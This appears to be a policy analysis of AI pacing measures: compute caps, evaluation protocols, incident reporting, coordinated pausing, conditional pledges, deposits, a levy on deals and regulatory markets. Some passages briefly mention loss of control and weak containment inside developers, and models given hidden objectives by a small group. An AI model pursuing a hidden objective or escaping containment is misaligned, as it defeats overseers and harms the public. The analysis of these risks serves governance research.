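A compute cap might move accidents from the developer to its customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. If total compute stayed the same and accidents rose in proportion to use, customers would experience about 2.7 times as many accidents. Monitoring for misuse grows by roughly the same factor in the example, which might prevent some of these accidents. The developer would run fewer experiments, so it would have fewer opportunities for accidents.

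### Capable open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it afterwards. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models. If this lag continues, people will be able to download the cyber capabilities of today's closed models in about half a year.

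An evaluation protocol therefore has to work before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case tests, including deliberately retraining a model for misuse. The protocol could also require developers to remove harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences added after training. But the protocol would protect people only from models whose developers followed it, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading open-weight developers.

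Careful tests could still let risk rise steadily if developers only have to show that each new model adds little to the risk from models already available. If ten releases in a row each added 5%, the total risk would rise by 63%. Bengio and colleagues make the same point without these figures. Assessors could avoid this gradual increase by comparing each release with a fixed baseline.

A cap on training runs could prevent new open-weight models above the limit, but only where governments enforced it. An American cap would affect Chinese models indirectly, by giving their developers less to copy. Incident reports would achieve less, because a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model. Investigators would need tools to trace an attack back to the model, and the Singapore document lists these tools as another research priority.

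### Models that developers have already trained

A limit on training can leave a dangerous existing model in use. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, explains that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest leading open models take up about one terabyte. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size could run on one of these clusters.

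Ordering a developer to delete the model might not help, because training creates many copies on different machines and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett concludes that governments would have to monitor the chips that run models, including small clusters, which would be much harder than monitoring training.

This is a strong argument for imposing a cap early, before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate the research that leads to one. But an early cap requires governments to recognise the danger in advance, and Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

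A cap on research compute could increase the use of a dangerous model by leaving the company more compute to serve customers. An evaluation protocol would help if it required developers to retest old models, since new tools and more compute per answer can make them more capable. An incident-reporting format could reveal harm that the original tests missed. Either the retests or the incident reports could lead a developer to restrict or withdraw a closed model, which isn't possible with an open-weight model.

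### Power in the hands of a few developers

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Bengio and colleagues project that the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. They also warn that one person or a small group might give a powerful model a hidden objective and use it to gain influence.

An evaluation protocol could include searches for hidden objectives. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but they disagree about whether ordinary security measures would prevent this kind of tampering. Incident reports would help only if someone was willing to report the company's leaders, so protecting whistleblowers might matter more than the format of the reports.

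A research cap could spread access to existing models by moving compute to customers, and make it harder for one company to pull far ahead. Enforcing the cap could have the opposite effect if governments follow Barnett's advice to limit how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and encourage them to rent computing power from cloud companies. This would keep chips in a few large data centres, where inspectors could count them, but would also give the cloud companies more control over who can develop AI.

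Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a single international organisation that would control the most advanced AI. It would need less intrusive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty.

### The chips that accumulate under a cap

When a cap ends, developers may have far more computing power than they were allowed to use, depending on what the cap limited. A cap on a company's total chips leaves little spare capacity, because the company first has to acquire more chips. Ending a cap on the share of compute used for research increases research compute by the same factor however long the cap has lasted, roughly fourfold in the earlier example.

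The longer a cap on training runs lasts, the larger the potential jump in run size when it ends. Suppose a cap holds the largest run at its current size while the worldwide stock of chips keeps growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. If the cap ended after one year, developers could carry out a run 3.3 times as large in the same amount of time. The run could be 11 times as large after two years and 36 times as large after three.

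Without the cap, developers would have trained models of several intermediate sizes and learned what went wrong with each. If the cap ended suddenly, they could skip those models. If the limit instead tripled every six months, it would take two years to exceed 36 times its old level, and researchers could study models at 3, 9 and 27 times the old limit along the way.

The jump might be smaller, because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips. But they might still buy many to serve customers, and could switch them to training once the cap ended. Governments might also add to the stock. Barnett warns that countries that expect a ban may stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity. A long public debate about a cap could therefore make it harder to enforce. Governments could reduce the jump by also limiting chip production, or by deciding in advance how to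 remove the cap in steps.

The table compares what each rule would do if developers followed it.

| Problem | Evaluation protocol | Incident format | Compute cap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrun safety research | Measures the gap; may speed up or slow down rivals | Can show that a danger is close | Delays new capabilities and some safety research | Models and forecasts; no real cap to study |
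| Undetected dangerous capabilities | Can find them, but may reassure falsely | Shows what tests missed | Leaves fewer new large models to check | Developers added safeguards after tests in 2025 |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Tests abilities and tendencies | Exposes weak containment | Delays more capable models; doesn't limit permissions | Simulations and the 2026 incidents |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Compares safeguards | Helps companies recognise attackers | Delays better large models; misses small tools | Good on capabilities, weaker on real-world harm |
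| Repeated accidents | Turns past accidents into tests | Lets others fix the same weakness | May move accidents to customers | Little incident data |
| Open-weight models | Works only before release | Misses most private use | Works only where governments enforce it | Measured gap of months behind closed models |
| Models already trained | Helps if developers must retest | Reveals harm in use | Leaves them in use, perhaps more widely | No reliable way to verify deletion |
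| Concentration of power | Might find hidden objectives | Needs whistleblowers | Depends on the design and on how governments enforce it | Mostly theoretical |

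## Do standards prepare the way for compute limits or replace them?

Shared tests and reports are easier to agree on than compute limits, so developers and governments will probably adopt them first. Adopting them could build the skills and trust needed for a limit, or it could use up the political effort that might have produced one.

### The case for starting with standards

A government that wanted to limit compute next year would need agreed definitions, auditors who could apply them, and a way to convince each developer that its rivals were complying. Standards can supply some of this in advance. Auditors who spend a year classifying computing jobs for a compute disclosure can make their early mistakes when a mistake won't force a company to slow down.

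Lifland calls audited disclosures a first step toward pacing for a similar reason. Fist and colleagues say their preferred way of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends that researchers develop ways of proving claims about AI work, such as that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones, so that governments have the option of pacing later.

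How well standards prepare the way for compute limits depends on which standard comes first. Auditors who check compute disclosures learn much of what enforcing a limit would require, but they learn nothing about counting chips from running a common test for biological risks.

Once violating a standard has consequences, it also needs some of the same enforcement tools as a compute limit. Lifland points out that even a rule that only requires safeguards has to stop companies without them from training, which requires the same checks for hidden chips.

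### The case against

An easy agreement lets politicians and companies say they have acted. OpenAI already presents its outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which does not limit compute. An industry may also accept a moderate rule to avoid a stricter one. Shipping states, for example, agreed to tanker equipment rules to escape a proposal for double hulls.

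Companies can also write the standard to suit themselves. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, point out that most members of the technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work for companies that will adopt the standards. ISO's standard for managing AI systems requires a business to set its own AI policy and objectives and document how it follows them. In China, by contrast, companies can't set their own targets, though the official ones may be badly chosen. A standards body authorised by the government requires models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

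Hadfield and Clark think private committees are suitable for setting screw thread standards, where the public has little at stake, but not for deciding how much risk society should accept. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that the leading developers have privately discussed creating a new safety body. Hadfield and Clark's objection would apply to that body if it decided which risks were acceptable, but much less if it only specified how to run a test.

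In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett consider whether a safety scheme could give people a false sense of security. They think the worry is overblown because AI governance experts agree that no single measure is enough. But legislators would have to pass a compute limit, and they may be easier to satisfy than experts.

### What would count as evidence

If standards prepare the way for compute limits, developers that have published compute figures for a year should be more willing to accept a limit on the compute they report. Auditors should gain power, and failed tests should start to have consequences. If standards replace limits, companies will cite their audits when they oppose a cap, and legislators will drop limits from bills in exchange for reports.

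A serious accident could lead governments to adopt a compute limit whether or not they had standards, which would confuse the comparison. A better test would be whether, after the same accident, governments with working audits imposed limits sooner than those without.

The evidence so far slightly favors the view that standards replace compute limits. During 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators much more access, but it also dropped its pledge to pause, and by November Amodei preferred capability thresholds to a compute cap. However, this evidence covers one company over less than a year, and standards could take longer to prepare the way for limits.

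### Designs that join the two

Several proposals avoid the choice by adding a costly requirement to a standard or by paying for restraint. None has been tried in full.

| Design | Who verifies | Who pays for a breach | What anyone has tried by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed test makes several developers pause | Preferably an auditor they share | The developer, under its contract | Outside tests, and pauses by single developers |
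| Each developer complies if enough others do | The other developers or a shared auditor | Every member, if the agreement collapses | OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators |
| Developers hand over deposits | An auditor | The developer, from money it has already paid | Apparently nothing among frontier developers |
| A broker charges a levy on deals between developers | The broker | The developer, which loses later deals | Apparently nothing |
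| Governments license private regulators | The regulators, which the government audits | The developer through fines, the regulator through its licence | A voluntary scheme that starts in California in January 2027 |

### A failed test that stops several developers

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
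3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Self-interest can support testing, and sometimes the first developer's pause, but it fails at the third step. Suppose a developer whose model has failed expects accidents to cost it $400 million if it continues. A three-month pause would cost it $300 million in lost sales if its rivals also paused, and $1 billion if they continued and took its customers. The developer will pause only if it expects its rivals to pause too.

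A rival with a similar model that hasn't failed may expect accidents to cost it only $100 million. Pausing with everyone else would still cost it $300 million, so it does better by continuing, even if it takes no customers from the developer that paused. Once the first developer expects this, it has no reason to pause either. The third step therefore needs an enforcer, and without one the second step may fail as well.

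OpenAI's complaint that its own September training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage is consistent with this. Testing by outsiders is much better established. METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 and two versions of Claude before their release in 2023, but concluded that they lacked the dangerous capabilities it was looking for. Those tests therefore didn't show what a developer would do if its model failed.

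Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could respond to public pressure alone, sign a contract with each other, give one auditor the power to start and end pauses, or obey a law that a regulator enforces. They consider the shared auditor especially promising for now, but think the law should eventually require pauses. Under a contract with other developers or with the auditor, a developer could pay the penalty and keep training. In the example, a penalty of $150 million wouldn't stop the rival, because continuing saves it at least $200 million.

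Developers could also misuse the trigger. A leading developer might dishonestly start a pause to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. At the final step, developers whose own models hadn't failed would probably want to resume first. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is much harder to agree on which results are bad enough to justify a pause, and Alaga and Schuett leave that threshold open.

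The scheme needs some control over compute to work well. A developer that stops a training run can still use the chips for other experiments, and Alaga and Schuett are unsure whether the pause should cover research itself or only its publication. A temporary cap on research compute would limit the improvements that build up during the pause. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that cloud companies could enforce a pause by restricting access to chips, though this wouldn't stop a developer that owns its data centres.

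### Commitments that depend on other developers

A developer that fears being the only one to comply can promise to comply once enough others do. Suppose there are four developers, and one that keeps to a compute cap loses 1 but makes AI safer, which is worth 0.4 to each of the four.

| Developers that keep the cap | Payoff to each that keeps it | Payoff to each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
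| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | – |

Keeping the cap is better than having no cap only if at least three developers take part. But if the agreement takes effect with three, each developer would like to be the one left out, because it would get 1.2 instead of 0.6. If the agreement requires all four, signing is each developer's best choice, because one that refuses gets 0 and one that signs risks nothing, since its promise has no force until the others sign.

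That rule also gives every developer a veto. If one developer will never sign, the other three each lose the 0.2 they could have had without that developer. The four could agree to require all their signatures at first and settle for three after a deadline, but then each would have a reason to hold out and hope that the others went ahead.

A conditional promise solves the problem of getting developers to join, but they can still cheat. Once all four have started complying, a developer that secretly breaks the cap gets 1.2 per period instead of 0.6 until the others notice and stop complying. If d is the discount factor from the earlier cap game and the others take k periods to notice, a developer gains nothing by cheating when dᵏ is at least 0.5, the same condition as before.

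Developers can also make separate public pledges, so that each pledge encourages the next. Suppose one developer will comply whatever the others do, a second will comply if at least one other does, a third if at least two others do, and the fourth only if all the others do. All four will end up complying. But if the first developer also waits for at least one other, none of them will start, even though all four would keep the cap if the others did. The group needs either a developer willing to go first or a contract under which all four start at once.

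*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But only their promise to admit evaluators was specific, and keeping it would burden them far less than a compute cap.

Public pledges also carry legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown. According to Finance.ua's *Пользователи ChatGPT, Claude, Grok и Gemini подали иск против разработчиков*, the plaintiffs say the agreement dates to the joint statement of July 2026 and reduces the value of their subscriptions. They accept that safety may require a slowdown but object to self-interested companies controlling it through private agreements.

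### Deposits

A deposit makes cheating more expensive without relying on a developer to pay a fine later. Suppose each of the four developers gives money to an independent body and loses it if an auditor finds a breach. A developer that cheats for four periods gains 0.6 in each, or 2.4 in total. If the auditor always finds the breach eventually, a deposit above 2.4 deters even a developer that doesn't care that the agreement will then collapse. If the auditor finds only half of such breaches, the deposit has to be above 4.8.

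The other developers could share any deposit that a cheater lost, which would give them less reason to forgive the cheater but more reason to make false accusations. The size of the deposit is a harder problem. In Gan's model, the expected penalty for a company worth $1 trillion had to be about $700 billion, which no company could hand over in advance. Deposits therefore work better for duties that are fairly easy to obey, such as filing an accurate disclosure, than for a compute cap that a developer could win the race by breaking.

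### A levy on cooperation

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes funding safety research from deals between competing developers. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. A broker would help developers share chips, data and designs, then charge a fee for the harm caused by the resulting faster progress.

The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which two developers decide when to launch AGI worth V. The first to launch spends I and gets most of the value, while the other gets a share S. The launch is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, the value is lost and each developer suffers damage of D. They can therefore expect

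first to launch: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

If V is $500 billion, I is $100 billion, D is $1 trillion, S is 20% and π is 63.2%, the first developer can expect to lose about $215 billion and the second about $305 billion. Each would rather be first than second, although both would be better off if neither launched. Kapelko calls the range of V in which this happens the "Suicide Region", which runs from about $264 billion to $925 billion with the other values unchanged. A developer that was sure its rival would wait would also wait, so the situation resembles a stag hunt.

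More safety research raises π and eventually closes the region. In this example, the chance of disaster has to fall from 36.8% to 3.3%. The broker would spend its fees on this research, and would set each fee at

λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

λ is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, τ is the time spent on it, μ is the growth rate of the developers' value, and k is the factor by which a deal multiplies their combined value. Suppose λ is 0.5 a year, τ is two years, μ is 50% a year and k is 1.02. A deal between two developers worth $500 billion each adds $20 billion to their value and brings the launch forward by about a month. The fee is about $14.7 billion, so they still gain from the deal.

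But if D is $2 trillion, the fee rises to about $29 billion and the developers have no reason to make the deal. In this example, they will use the broker only if each is worth more than about 37% of D. The levy therefore raises no money when possible damage is many times what the companies are worth, which is the case that most worries supporters of pacing.

Developers could also avoid the fee by negotiating directly with each other. Kapelko assumes that this would cost them more than the fee, because they would have to find compatible assets, agree on intellectual property and check each other's compliance. Those tasks seem unlikely to cost $14.7 billion. Kapelko adds that the broker could exclude developers that bypassed it from later deals, but two developers that already worked well together could keep dealing directly.

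The scheme also depends on what the fees pay for. The chance of disaster would take 6.8 years to fall to 3.3% if safety research continued at its original rate, but 2.8 years if the fees raised λ by 0.5 each year. However, some safety research also makes models more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded research does this, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. A tax on research compute would discourage racing more directly, but a government would have to collect it.

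### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark would have the government decide what regulation must achieve and let private regulators compete to achieve it. Each company would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could set technical rules, monitor the company and fine it. The government would test the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose methods didn't work. Clark works for Anthropic, a company that such a system would regulate.

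Their example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. To get a licence, a testing company would have to convince a group of experts that its methods gave high confidence that attackers couldn't use a model to help make certain toxins. The experts would raise the requirements as methods improved, and the testing companies would compete on cost and efficiency.

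A government could use the same structure for a compute limit, although Hadfield and Clark don't propose this. It might cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute and license private bodies to check compliance. One body might rely on job logs and interviews, and another on hardware that records what chips do. Competition among them could improve methods that are still immature, while the government kept control of the limit.

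The small number of frontier developers is a serious problem for this design. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies may be too few to support competing regulators. They expect governments to benefit from supervising perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. With only four or five developers, it might be simpler for governments to supervise them directly. If two regulators covered the whole industry, a government might also hesitate to revoke either one's licence.

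Private regulators also have a reason to please the companies that choose them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Hadfield and Clark also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which came after government inspectors had repeatedly warned that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate. In both cases the government relied on private checks without supervising them properly. A market in AI regulators would need well-funded officials who understood the technology.

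California will soon try part of this. A state Senate press release describes a voluntary framework, starting on 1 January, in which independent verification organisations assess AI models. GovBuddy's *SB 813* dates the governor's approval of the law to 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. An Assembly committee analysis, written before the bill's final version, describes audits that check compliance with state law or apply an "advanced safety standard".

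The California scheme will show whether a state can identify competent auditors and whether companies want those auditors' approval. But developers don't have to hire an auditor, so the scheme won't test how auditors behave when a company needs their approval to operate. If the state later made the audits compulsory and required auditors to check compute too, that would be good evidence that standards can lead to compute limits.
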